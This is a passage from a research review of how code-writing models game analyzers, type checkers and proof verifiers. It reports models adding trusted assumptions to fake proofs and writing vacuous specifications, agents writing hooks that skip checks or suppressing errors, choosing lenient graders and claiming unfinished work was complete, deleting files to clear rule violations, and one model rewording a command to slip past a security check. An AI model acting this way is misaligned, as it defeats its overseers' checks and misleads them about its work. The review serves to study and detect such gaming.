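*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* comes closest to an independent check of REAL. It retrained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models on SecCodePLT+ with REAL's detectors in the reward, then graded them on 164 unseen tasks with functional and safety tests that were not used in training. It ran each version three times.

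The training reward kept rising for both models. But for the 3-billion-parameter model, the share of programs that passed both kinds of test eventually began to fall and ended at 38.8 percent. The larger model reached 57.1 percent. Yao and colleagues had reported 60.4 and 61.6 percent on the same benchmark when they used their own detectors as graders.

The difference for the smaller model is more than 20 points, but the grading may not explain all of it. The second team used a different training algorithm and trained for a long time, perhaps past the model's best point. The final score also requires a program to be both correct and secure, so a drop could come from more insecure programs or from more broken ones. The result is consistent with the idea that faults built up where the analyzers couldn't detect them, but it doesn't show that this happened.

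The same researchers tested their own reward, FALCON, which runs each program against attack scripts and lowers the reward only when it observes a violation. With FALCON in place of REAL's detectors, the models scored 49.3 and 68.7 percent. This comparison somewhat favours FALCON, because its reward and the safety tests both come from running the code. The detectors were still useful, since averaging the two rewards produced better results than either alone. Averaging REAL's reward with that of a learned security model, which also judges code without running it, did no better than REAL's reward alone.

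The choice of analyzer also matters. On another benchmark, the researchers found that CodeQL, a widely used security analyzer, missed 66 percent of insecure cases and raised false alarms on 18 percent of secure ones. Rad and colleagues measure an analyzer by the share of good code that passes minus the share of bad code that passes, which gives CodeQL a score of 0.16 (0.82 − 0.66). Their theory predicts that training against such a tool would still help, but the margin is small. Yao and colleagues had also found CodeQL ineffective on SecCodePLT+, one reason they built their own detectors.

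### Fewer findings, few other gains

In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) compared reinforcement learning and other techniques with a method that takes much less compute, which is to have the model write several programs and keep the one that analyzers rank highest. At four attempts per task, analyzers reported clearly fewer issues in code from Kadam's two reinforcement-learning models than in code chosen by this method.

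The trained models' advantage mostly disappeared on measures that the analyzers don't compute. Differences in code complexity were within the margin of error, as were differences on a benchmark of security tests and on another that attacks the finished programs. Language-model judges preferred the trained version of one model but showed no clear preference between versions of the other. Human raters scored the trained models' code 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

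Kadam's three training methods, including reinforcement learning, affected correctness differently in the two models. On HumanEval+, they scored 5.7 to 8.5 points lower than the cheaper method with one model and 2.3 to 6.5 points higher with the other. The results showed no clear difference on problems from contests held after the models' training data ended.

Kadam's human ratings look far less favourable than Robeyns and Aitchison's, but Kadam used a tougher baseline. Robeyns and Aitchison compared their model with one that had no quality reward, whereas Kadam's alternative also selects code with analyzers. Kadam's results give no sign that reinforcement learning made the code less secure, but they show that analyzer findings can fall sharply without a matching gain in security or readability, and that correctness can fall at the same time.

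### The missing count

No published study appears to have counted reflection, `eval`, `any` or suppression comments in a model's code before and after training against a static analyzer. None appears to have rescored such a model with a second full analyzer that wasn't used in the reward, either. Sijwali and Saha's text-matching count comes closest, but it is too crude and too small to be conclusive. Kadam's issue counts aren't an independent check, because they include findings from the same tools that ranked the programs.

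The omission is typical of the field. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code and found that only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve. A training study that reports fewer warnings and a higher test score meets the usual standard, but readers can't tell from either number whether the model shifted toward code the analyzer doesn't check.

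In REAL, training raised the share of the largest model's programs that passed mypy from 16 to 92 percent. Part of the task was to add missing annotations, and mypy normally accepts `Any` as an annotation. The model may have learned to write precise types, or to write `Any` wherever a precise type was difficult. Yao and colleagues have published their code and data, so another team could retrain the model and count how often it writes `Any`.

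## What happens when the reward comes from a proof checker?

A program verifier gives a much stronger guarantee than mypy or Bandit because it must prove that a program meets its specification on every input, and it rejects the program if the proof fails. A model therefore tends to lose reward for writing obscure code, as it does with REAL's cautious detectors.

### From code to proof obligations

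Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, developed at Microsoft Research. The programmer writes the specification into the code as preconditions, which must hold when a method starts, and postconditions, which must hold when it ends. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, use the example of a method that searches a list `a` for a value `x`. Partly in plain words, it looks like this:

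```
method Find(a, x) returns (i)
  ensures 0 <= i <= a.Length
  ensures if i < a.Length then a[i] == x
  ensures no position before i holds x
{
  i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant no position before i holds x
  {
    if a[i] == x { return; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which together require `Find` to return the first position of `x`, or the length of the list if `x` isn't there. The `invariant` lines are proof annotations. A loop may run any number of times, so Dafny needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds before every round.

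Dafny turns all this into proof obligations, logical statements that must all be true for the program to be correct:

- The invariants hold at the start. Here `i` is 0, and there are no earlier positions.
- Each round preserves the invariants. The loop moves on only if `a[i]` is not `x`, so `x` still doesn't occur before the new `i`.
- The postconditions hold at every exit. Either the method has just found `x`, or it has reached the end of the list without finding it.
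- Every access to the list stays within its bounds.
- The loop ends, because `a.Length - i` shrinks each time.

Z3, an automatic solver, tries to prove each obligation, and Dafny reports the ones Z3 can't prove. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) notes that the solver sometimes fails on a true statement but never accepts a false one. Dafny is therefore sound, assuming the solver and the translation into logic contain no errors, but it has false positives. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) does not assume either is correct, and uses AI agents to build separately verified programs that check the solver's answers.

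The proof covers only what the specification requires. Without the last two postconditions of `Find`, Dafny would accept a method that always returns 0.

### Trusted constructs

Verifiers also have escape hatches, which serve much the same purpose as TypeScript's `any`. Ma and colleagues sort them into three families:

- unchecked assumptions, which tell the solver to treat a statement as true
- axioms, admitted proofs and external code, which state a result without a proof, or make a promise about code whose body the verifier doesn't check
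- directives that exclude part of a program from verification

*TLA-Verus* (2026), a study of proofs in the Rust verifier Verus, explains that programmers need constructs that assume facts without proof, because hardware, libraries and the environment lie outside the verified code. But a model can also use one inside a proof to assume what it was supposed to prove, and Verus will still report zero errors.

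*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes this as a common form of cheating in proofs written by language models. In its example, a function has to report whether every number in a list is below a threshold, and the model's proof just assumes they all are. Both papers handle the problem by comparing the model's program with the original and rejecting only the trusted constructs the model added.

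*Vero* (2026) tests whether AI agents can build whole verified repositories in Lean, a language and proof checker that can list the axioms behind each proof. Its grader rejected 368 results because they depended on axioms that weren't on an approved list. Most likely, not all were attempts to cheat. The rejections were concentrated in tasks with large finite domains, where an agent may try to check every case by running compiled code. Lean records trust in compiled code as an extra axiom.

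The Vero grader also checks for tricks that add no axiom, such as substituting an empty definition for a standard one that the specification relies on. These tricks don't appear in a list of axioms, so the grader applies further rules and uses a language model to judge suspicious cases.

### When the model writes the specification

The easiest way to satisfy a verifier is to specify very little about what the program must do. Yan and colleagues trained models to add preconditions, postconditions and proof annotations to Dafny programs that had no specifications. In one version, the reward depended only on whether the result was valid Dafny and whether it verified.

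The models learned to write weak specifications. One program searches a grid for a princess and returns her position. The reference specification guarantees that the returned square contains her, but the one written by a model trained on the verifier's verdict guaranteed only that each coordinate was at least −1 and less than the width of the grid. Another specification included the postcondition that 500 is at most 5,000, which is true whatever the program does.

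To measure this, Yan and colleagues compared each specification with a reference written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A specification counts as at least as strong if it allows every input that the reference allows and guarantees at least as much about the result. Dafny can check this by proving two statements:

```
reference precondition ⇒ new precondition
reference precondition ⇒ (new postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition)
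```

In a second version of the training, models earned extra reward for passing this comparison. Each cell below gives the percentage of 512 unseen programs that verified, followed by the percentage with a specification at least as strong as the reference:

| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Verifier reward only | With reward for strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 41.6 / 22.1 | 86.0 / 27.0 | 72.4 / 40.4 |
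| 3B | 48.0 / 26.6 | 85.2 / 30.7 | 75.0 / 44.7 |
| 7B | 53.3 / 27.9 | 89.1 / 30.7 | 78.1 / 49.8 |
| 14B | 62.9 / 34.2 | 92.6 / 37.3 | 85.9 / 55.3 |

When the verifier was the only source of reward, the largest model's verification rate rose by 30 percentage points, but its share of strong specifications rose by only 3 points. Among the specifications that verified, the strong share fell from about 54 to 40 percent. Some useful specifications probably count as weak because they guarantee something different from the reference, but that applies equally before and after training.

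Training on the verifier's verdict apparently did more than filter out failures. Yan and colleagues' training curves show the share of strong specifications falling as training went on, but removing only failing outputs would never make strong, verified specifications rarer. A trivial postcondition works for every program, like the list of trains in Helff and colleagues' puzzles, so writing one is an easy habit to learn.

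*SpecRL* (2026) describes an incentive to write empty specifications, because one that verifies can score higher than a meaningful one that doesn't. Its training method therefore gives no reward for trivial specifications, added assumptions or changes to the original code.

### A reward for each proved obligation

Ma and colleagues give the model a specification that it must return unchanged, so it cannot choose its own. In the annotation repair task, the model also receives correct code and writes only the missing proof annotations. In the code generation task, it writes both the code and the proof. The model works as an agent for up to 20 turns, during which it can run the verifier, run the program and submit any number of times, and its best submission counts.

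A pass-or-fail reward teaches a model nothing when all its attempts fail, so the researchers based the reward on Dafny's list of failed obligations. They sorted obligations into five categories and counted in advance how many of each a task requires. If a category has N obligations and the verifier reports e failures in it, then:

```
r = max(0, N − e) / N
Ω = sum of (w × r) / sum of w
```

The sums run over the categories that the task involves, and w is the category's weight:

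| Category | Code generation | Annotation repair |
|---|---|---|
| Postconditions | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Preconditions of called methods | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Safety, such as list bounds | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Loop invariants | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Termination | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose a code generation task has four postconditions and two safety obligations, and a submission fails one postcondition. Then r is 0.75 for postconditions and 1 for safety, so Ω is (0.75 + 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.83. A pass-or-fail reward would be 0 for this submission.

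The counts come from the task, so a model can't raise its score by setting itself easy obligations, such as a loop invariant that is always true. The weights prevent a similar problem. With equal weights, a program with trivial invariants and no proof of its postcondition scored about as well as one with a proof of the postcondition for a simple case.

For annotation repair, the researchers also took statements from a reference proof, hid them from the model and tested whether its annotations were strong enough to prove them. Adding these statements as extra loop invariants made the test unreliable, because a verifier assumes a loop's invariants at the start of an iteration when it proves that the iteration preserves them, so each hidden statement helped to prove itself. When the researchers tried this on proofs with deliberately empty annotations, most of the hidden statements passed. Checking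 each statement separately cut the pass rate by roughly two-thirds.

### An audit that outranks the verifier

Each submission also goes through an integrity audit. The audit extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original. Changes in layout don't matter, but a weaker postcondition or an extra precondition fails. A separate proof check looks for trusted constructs that the model has added. The score is:

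```
s = Ω − 1 (if the audit fails)
      − 3 (if the proof check fails)
      + 2 (if the program verifies and passes the audit)
```

This ranks the possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Changed specification, even if the program verifies | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that relies on an added trusted construct | −2 or less |

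The reward penalizes submitting nothing because most early submissions score near zero. Without this penalty, models increasingly submitted nothing during the first twenty steps of training.

Comparing specifications is the more reliable part of the audit, since the original is available and the submission either matches it or doesn't. The proof check uses a list of constructs for each language, so it misses anything not on the list. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and the axiom-free tricks in Vero show why it matters.

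### Results with the audit in place

The largest model, with 35 billion parameters, went from solving 66.1 percent to 93.5 percent of held-out code generation tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs written by people. With a pass-or-fail reward under the same conditions, it reached 71.0 percent, and training it to imitate reference solutions lowered its score to 53.2 percent. Part of the gain came from a helper model, trained on annotation repair, that rewrote the proof in each submission. Without the helper, the largest model solved 88.7 percent.

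The trained model also did better with a language and verifier it hadn't trained on. On a set of Rust programs checked with Verus, its success rate in code generation rose from 17.2 to 36.6 percent. Smaller models gained less on DafnyBench, where the 14-billion-parameter version went from 41.8 to 50.0 percent.

These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best checkpoint using the same held-out tasks on which they reported results, and DafnyBench supplied only 124 of those tasks for code generation. They also used the same verifier and audit to train and grade the models, as the REAL experiment did with its detectors. That is less of a problem here, since a program that passes comes with a proof. But neither the training reward nor the grading would catch a weak specification or a construct missing from the list.

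Another benchmark, SWE-Proof, shows how far a proof can be from the code people use. Each task takes a bug from a real Python project and specifies the correct behaviour for a small, separate program. The model writes that program and proves it correct with Nagini, a verifier for Python. The 35-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 56.3 to 100 percent.

In a further experiment, the model also had to fix the bug in the project itself, and a fix counted as successful if it passed the project's own tests. With the helper, the share of bugs fixed rose from 59.6 to 72.5 percent. Without it, the share of proofs that succeeded rose from 84.4 to 89.9 percent, but the share of bugs fixed showed no significant trend.

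### How often did the models cheat?

Early in training on DafnyBench, between 10 and 45 percent of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. The failure rate fell in every run, to near zero for the largest model. On SWE-Proof code generation, the failure rate ended at 0.4 percent.

Not all of these failures were cheating. In one annotation repair task, the model rewrote a `for` loop as a `while` loop, which broke the rule against changing the code but did not weaken the specification. Later in the same episode, it reasoned sensibly about a missing invariant and then submitted an almost empty program, probably by accident. Dafny reported success because there was nothing left to prove. The audit lowered the score to −0.6, and the model's next submission was a complete, genuine proof.

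Ma and colleagues don't give a separate rate for added trusted constructs in the main runs. In the experiment with real bug fixes, no submission contained one. They publish an example from another run, in which the task was impossible. The specification required a whole number whose square lay strictly between two bounds, and another method called it with the bounds 4 and 8. No such number exists. The model worked this out and added an unchecked assumption, and Dafny reported that it had proved everything. The submission scored −3, but would have scored 3 without the audit. In its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check.

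This is clear evidence that a model can deliberately look for a gap in the checking. However, it is a single case from early in training, and the model had no honest way to finish the proof. The paper doesn't report how common such reasoning was.

Ma and colleagues report no training run without the audit, and even the pass-or-fail reward they used for comparison required an honest proof. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a great deal under a strict audit, but not how much cheating the audit prevented. They argue that training without the audit would have favoured cheating, since an assumption always verifies. This seems likely, because in Re:Form a reward based on the verdict alone did favour empty promises.

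### When the given specification is weak

An audit protects the specification it is given, even if that specification is poor. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems with Dafny specifications. A check gave no reward to programs that changed the specification or used certain trusted constructs. The average reward on unseen problems rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent of the maximum, though it included a little credit for programs that compiled but didn't verify.

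Tan then read the model's answers to the five problems that the training software had logged. In one, about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result not be negative. The model returned 0, which satisfied the verifier but didn't solve the problem. In another, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

Tan classifies both as specification hacking, but their consequences differ. The cowbell program is wrong despite its proof. The program that calls the helper gives the right answer, so the only harm is that the model earns a reward without learning to solve the problem. Five problems are too few to show how much of the gain came from either.

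For the next run, Tan started with a larger set of 2,334 tasks and had a language model rate how faithful, revealing and difficult each one was. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 tasks. The average reward on unseen tasks peaked at 24.7 percent and fell to 9.7 percent by the end. The filter also removed easy problems, so the lower scores don't measure how much the first model had relied on weak specifications. A larger model that could read the verifier's errors and try up to four times did better, solving 31.1 percent of unseen tasks at the end of training, up from 5.4 percent before it.

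### Three levels of "verified"

Weak specifications don't require any training. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much the word "verified" guarantees when an existing model writes Dafny code, and separated three properties:

- Acceptance: the verifier reports no errors.
- Binding: at least one postcondition refers to a property defined in a separate specification.
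- Fidelity: the specification captures what the user wanted.

They reproduced an earlier method in which a model solves Python problems by writing Dafny, which a compiler then translates. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, they got these results on three benchmarks. The last two rows are percentages of the accepted programs:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
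| Any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Tied to a defined specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The prompt probably explains most of the gap between 99.1 and 1.9 percent. It contained an example from the original method that gives a list of expected results instead of a postcondition for the main function. Dafny assumes these results during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The model followed the example, so the result isn't evidence that it was avoiding proofs. Vempaty and colleagues say they didn't test other prompts or models, so they can't isolate the cause.

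A program can also fail the binding test and still carry a useful guarantee. A postcondition that the result is twice the input specifies exactly what the program does, but it fails because it doesn't refer to anything in a separate file. A postcondition that refers to an always-true property in such a file would pass. It is more telling that 94.7 percent of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition at all. For those, Dafny had checked properties such as termination, but not whether the answer was right. Most of the programs did work, since 92.6 percent of all samples passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but the verifier's approval added little to that evidence.

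Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any component that isn't tied to a specification. They used it to produce Rust code and ran the fully verified programs on hidden tests. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.48 percent), and on another, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82 percent). Incomplete specifications could have caused these failures, but so could errors in the translation to Rust, in the code that runs the tests, or in the tests themselves. The study doesn't separate these causes.

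A direct check of the specifications gives better evidence that many were inadequate. On the second benchmark, 1,316 programs had passed both verification and the hidden tests. The researchers compared each program's preconditions with the intended ones and turned each postcondition into a test that should accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Only 535 programs (41 percent) passed every check.

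## What do coding agents do when a type checker blocks their work?

A coding agent can respond to a type error by correcting the code or by using an escape hatch such as `any`. It can also disable the check, unlike the models in most of the training experiments, which could only submit a program. Some researchers have studied these choices by counting type constructs in the code that agents contribute to public projects. Others have put agents in a repository full of type errors and recorded what the agents did.

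### How much `any` do agents add?

Lee and colleagues compared agents and people using pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Their data came from the collection described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which has 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. They started with 33,596 of these and 5,080 pull requests by people, then used a text filter followed by a language model to select the ones that changed types in TypeScript code. This left 545 by agents and 269 by people.

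Agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request on average, compared with 0.24 times for people. A ninefold difference in samples of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance. Agents also more often used type assertions and the exclamation mark that declares a value isn't missing.

Cursor added about 2.5 uses of `any` for every one it removed, and OpenAI's Codex added about 2.3. GitHub Copilot's pull requests removed more uses than they added.

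Uses of `any` were very unevenly distributed across pull requests. Lee and colleagues report an effect size of 0.32, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the counts. The difference is 1.92, so the spread must be about 6. Because a pull request can't add `any` fewer than zero times, a spread that large around an average of 2 means that a minority of pull requests added it many times and most added it a few times or not at all.

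Part of the difference may come from the size of the changes. Lee and colleagues counted `any` per pull request, not per line of code, and agents used more type features of nearly every kind, including the ones that make checking stricter:

| | Different advanced type features per pull request | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6.74 | 50.0% |
| Cursor | 5.96 | 50.6% |
| Devin | 5.79 | 42.4% |
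| GitHub Copilot | 5.57 | 33.0% |
| OpenAI Codex | 5.50 | 60.3% |
| People | 2.66 | 25.3% |

An agent that writes a whole new component has many more places to put an `any` than a person who corrects one declaration. The filtering may have widened this gap, because it kept 5.3 percent of the human pull requests but only 1.6 percent of the agents'. The tasks in the two samples may therefore differ systematically, as Lee and colleagues warn.

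Lee and colleagues conclude that agents "prioritize compilation success over long-term type soundness". Finished pull requests can't establish that this is why agents write `any`, because they don't show whether the type checker had reported an error first, or whether the agent would have written `any` anyway, as many programmers do in test code. They also don't link the habit to training, which would require the before-and-after count missing from the REAL experiment. The collection ends on 1 August 2025, so all of these agents are more than a year old.

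Maintainers accepted 45.8 percent of the agents' pull requests and 25.3 percent of the human ones, and Lee and colleagues suggest that projects may be accumulating type problems without noticing. But maintainers rejected 42.6 percent of the agents' pull requests and 2.6 percent of the human ones. About 72 percent of the human pull requests were neither accepted nor rejected, compared with about 12 percent of the agents'. Among pull requests that got a decision, the human ones had a higher acceptance rate, about 91 percent compared with 52 percent for the agents'.

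There is no sign that reviewers penalize `any`. Copilot, the only agent that removed more uses of `any` than it added, had the lowest acceptance rate of the five agents, while Codex and Cursor had the highest. This could easily be a coincidence, since there are only five agents and people may use them for quite different jobs.

### A repository with 258 type errors

An August 2026 experiment recorded what an agent did when a type checker blocked its work. The researchers asked DeepSeek v4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to prepare a Python package for release. The agent had to add a small marker file indicating that the package supports type checking, write a hook (a script that runs before every commit and can stop it), and then commit its work to the project's history. The instructions required the hook to run the type checker mypy on all Python files in the source folder and to block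 the commit if mypy found errors.

The researchers put 258 type errors in that folder, so a correct hook would block the model's commit until the model fixed them. In 69 of 100 runs, the model didn't fix them. It usually wrote a hook that checked only the Python files in the commit. The marker file isn't Python code, so mypy has nothing to check when a commit adds only that file.

This could be an honest misreading, since many projects write their hooks to check only the changed files, which is faster. To test this, the researchers added a paragraph to the instructions saying that a grader would check that the hook ran on every Python file and would undo the commit if it didn't. They tried five descriptions of the grader: a text-matching script, a language model, a human, a senior engineer who maintains the code, and just "a grader".

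The model took fewer shortcuts when it expected a strong grader. Shortcuts fell less when it expected the text-matching script than when it expected the senior engineer, and the kind of shortcut changed too. With the script, the most common choice was a hook that contained the instruction to check every file but carried it out only when the commit included a Python file. In its reasoning, the model often guessed that the script would search only for the text of the instruction.

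All five descriptions stated the requirement in the same words, so differences in clarity can't explain why the model behaved differently from one to the next. It was adjusting its work to what each grader was likely to notice. Misreading the requirement may explain some runs, but not why the model's behavior changed with the grader. In several runs, the model reasoned that "all Python files" could mean all the files in the commit, and that the grader would tell it if this was wrong.

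A second task from the same researchers helps separate these two kinds of behaviour. DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a chart-drawing program faster without changing the charts, in a project that had temporarily switched off its automatic test of speed and appearance. In one run, the model reached the target speed by making the charts wrong, noted that the automatic tests wouldn't catch this, and presented the work as finished. Cases this blatant occurred in only 2 of 77 runs.

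The researchers restarted that run many times from a point just before the decision. When they inserted a notice that the test was running again, the cheating stopped. A similar notice that the test was still off made little difference, so the model was responding to the test and not just to the interruption. This is stronger evidence than the model's written reasoning because it shows that expecting the check changed the model's behaviour.

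In another run, the timings were unreliable because the computer was busy, and the model used rough arithmetic to convince itself that its program was fast enough. The same notice didn't help here. The model declared the work ready in 73 of 96 restarts without the notice and in 55 of 57 with it, reasoning that the test would show whether anything was wrong. An agent that has convinced itself this way isn't hiding anything from the checker, so a better checker gives it no reason to behave better, but a working test would still stop the faulty code.

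### What happened when the instructions forbade suppression

The researchers gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, a stricter version of the type-checking task that left little room for misunderstanding. The hook had to cover every file, not just those in the commit. The model could not change mypy's settings, and it had to fix the errors properly instead of suppressing them with comments.

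The model still took shortcuts, mainly by skipping the hook when it made the commit, writing a hook that ran mypy but never blocked anything, or adding the suppression comments that the instructions had forbidden. A published excerpt of its reasoning includes speculation that skipping the hook "might be considered cheating" and that the evaluation might check only that the files existed.

These shortcuts leave traces in different places. A hook that never blocks is visible in the hook file, suppression comments are visible in the committed code, and a skipped hook shows up only in the command history. The researchers described four graders with increasing access, from one that checked only whether the files existed to one that read the hook, all the changes and the command history. The rate of shortcuts fell steadily as the grader's access grew.

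They also examined what the model did after it had cheated:

- They let it choose what a grader would review. In runs where it had taken a shortcut, it almost always chose the review that would miss the problem. In a run where it had fixed the errors, it always chose the more thorough one.
- They blocked its attempt to skip the hook and told it to fix the type errors. More often than not, it tried a different workaround, which in some cases meant disabling the hook for the length of the commit and then restoring it.
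- They asked whether the task was complete and correct. Its reasoning acknowledged that it wasn't in 92 percent of cases, but its answer admitted this in only 33 percent.

The first two tests began with a handful of runs in which the model had already cheated, so they show what it does after it starts cheating but not how often it starts. Together with the third test, they make it hard to believe that the model thought it had followed the instructions.

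### Why agents disabled the check

Most of these shortcuts disabled the check. The model changed which files mypy checked, whether it ran, or whether its result had any effect, and running mypy properly would still report the 258 errors. The main exception was suppression comments, which are an escape hatch. None of the shortcuts described in the experiment involved a feature that mypy doesn't model.

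The amount of work probably explains this. One change to the hook deals with all 258 errors, while suppressing them takes edits throughout the source folder. Rewriting each piece of code so that mypy can no longer follow it would take about as much effort as fixing the types. The model also controlled the hook, since the task required the model to write it.

Many projects run their checks on a server where an agent can't change the configuration. The easiest remaining shortcut would be an escape hatch. If the project also rejected new escape hatches, an agent trying to avoid the work would have to look for real gaps in the analysis. The experiment didn't cover that situation. Its results are good evidence that some agents will avoid fixing type errors when they can, but little evidence about whether they would find or use a soundness gap.

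### When suppression is the right answer

Forbidding agents from ever suppressing warnings would also be a mistake, because some warnings are false and some real faults need a human decision. Two systems let an agent suppress warnings under rules that its designers set in advance.

*AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) describes agents that add types to old JavaScript projects. They write the types in comments and run TypeScript's checker until no errors remain. Their most important rule is not to change what the program does. If an agent can't remove an error without doing so, it suppresses the error and writes down why. It marks real bugs for a person to review. If the code works but TypeScript can't describe it, for instance when the program relies on JavaScript converting text to a number, the agent gives a neutral explanation.

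The suppression comment they use is safer than the `@ts-ignore` comment described earlier, because TypeScript reports an error if the next line has no error to suppress. When somebody later fixes the code, that report prompts them to remove the comment, so old suppressions don't pile up.

The system enforces its main rule automatically by converting the code to plain JavaScript after every edit and comparing the result with the original. It therefore detects any change in behaviour, even in a project without tests. This check can't detect unnecessary suppressions or wrong types, because comments and types don't affect the converted code.

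Pohle tested the system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two company projects with 81,000 lines of code and 633 type errors. It removed or suppressed all the errors in 20 minutes for about 25 dollars, while an experienced developer had needed a full working day. On average, the agents added 383 suppressions that Pohle considered necessary and 26 that they could have avoided. If each suppression covers one error, the agents suppressed nearly two-thirds of the errors.

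That is a reasonable first step for an old project, since the checker can now catch new errors and the known ones are labelled. But an unknown share of the 383 suppressions mark real bugs, which the agents couldn't fix because they weren't allowed to change the program's behaviour, and the clean report doesn't show them. The avoidable suppressions occurred mostly because the agents didn't trace an error to its source. For example, they suppressed an error in several places where the program used a value instead of correcting the one place that caused it.

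*CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes a similar system for SonarQube, a tool that reports bugs, security problems and poor style in Java code. One agent first decides whether a warning deserves a fix by considering whether the rule applies, whether the developer may have violated it on purpose, and whether a fix would break something. A second agent then either fixes the code or suppresses the warning.

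One of their examples shows why the first decision matters. SonarQube reported that a class never used one of its private fields and recommended deleting it. This was a false positive because SonarQube didn't model the code that one of the project's libraries generated during compilation. That code used the field, so deleting it would have broken the program. SonarQube's makers later added special treatment for this case.

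SonarQube accepts a comment that hides all warnings on one line, or an annotation that hides one rule throughout a method or class. Joos and colleagues tell the second agent to prefer the comment, because an annotation on a whole class may also hide warnings in code added later.

After every change, the project must still build, SonarQube must no longer report the warning or any new one, and the project's own tests must pass. Using the small model GPT-4.1 mini, the system produced a change that met all three conditions for 96.8 percent of 1,000 warnings from 106 projects. It judged 304 of the warnings to be false positives and got suppressions approved for 303 of them.

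The approval rate for suppressions is weak evidence that they were correct. A suppression comment silences the warning without changing the program, so the project still builds and its tests still pass. Checking for these three results can catch a bad fix but almost never a bad suppression. One of the researchers inspected 100 of the warnings that the agent had called false positives and found that 19 deserved a fix. Of 191 warnings that the agent had decided to fix, it had misjudged only 5.

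The agent made most of its mistakes where the automatic checks couldn't detect them. The 19 percent may not hold for all 304 suppressions, because the inspected sample contained one warning for each of SonarQube's rules, so rare rules counted as much as common ones. Most of the warnings in the dataset concerned style and maintainability, so wrongly suppressing one would seldom cause a failure. Human programmers may do no better, since about three in ten suppressions hid a correct warning in the Java projects that Liargkovas and colleagues studied, though they used a different tool and a different definition of a false positive.

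### `unsafe` code in translated Rust

There is much less evidence on how often models write `unsafe` in Rust than there is on `any`. The question matters most for translation from C, because C programs constantly use raw pointers and the most literal Rust translation puts them in unsafe blocks.

*Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) describes RustPrint, a system designed to address unsafe code during translation. Its agents have a tool that counts the word `unsafe` in each Rust file. They run it after edits to track their progress towards fully safe code and to find files that need a new design.

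This count reveals the use of unsafe blocks, which a successful compile does not. But it is a crude target. The tool matches text, so it also counts the word "unsafe" in comments, and it treats a block with one unsafe operation the same as a block with fifty. An agent could lower the count by merging several blocks into one, without making the program safer. A count of zero is much more informative than a low one, because it means the translated files contain no unsafe blocks.

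### What newer models do

Most of the models in these studies date from 2025. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested more recent ones from Anthropic, using a checker that enforces a project's own rules instead of its types. Such a rule might forbid code that handles stored data from depending on code that handles web pages. Wynter planted violations in 25 pull requests for open-source projects and ran each model five times on each, for a total of 125 runs per model and set-up.

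Some agents removed the violation by deleting or emptying a file that the pull request had added, and the new feature went with it. The checker is right to report nothing in such a case, since the code that broke the rule no longer exists. This is the agent's version of the empty programs that Yao and colleagues' early models learned to write. The table gives the number of runs out of 125 in which it happened:

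| Model | No checker | Checker reports violations | Checker also reports deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (large) | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Pressure from a checker can't be the main cause of the deletions, because the two larger models deleted files at least as often without one. In those runs, Wynter had removed all trace of the checker, and the models had instructions to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems. Deleting a doubtful file may have seemed a safe way to comply. Fable 5.1 deleted far fewer files once the checker reported what was wrong and where. When the checker also flagged deletions, Fable 5.1 repaired the violation every time by the study's main measure.

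These numbers may not apply to type errors, which agents can usually correct without knowing a project's unwritten rules. The agents also couldn't compile the code or run tests, so they couldn't see what a deletion broke. Wynter's company sells the checker, which is a reason for caution about the size of the improvement, but the checker could not have caused the deletions that agents made without it.

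Information about agents at work on ordinary tasks comes mainly from the companies that build them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that the model tried to get around a broken hook in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses monitored during the company's internal use. In one case, a faulty security check was blocking all of the model's version-control commands. The model reworded a routine command so that the check wouldn't recognize it, but another safeguard stopped the command.

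This figure isn't comparable to DeepSeek v4 Pro's 69 in 100, which is thousands of times higher. Anthropic counted all monitored responses, and in most of them no check was blocking the model. In the study of 258 type errors, every run included one by design. A useful comparison would require the number of times a check blocked the model, which Anthropic's percentage does not provide.

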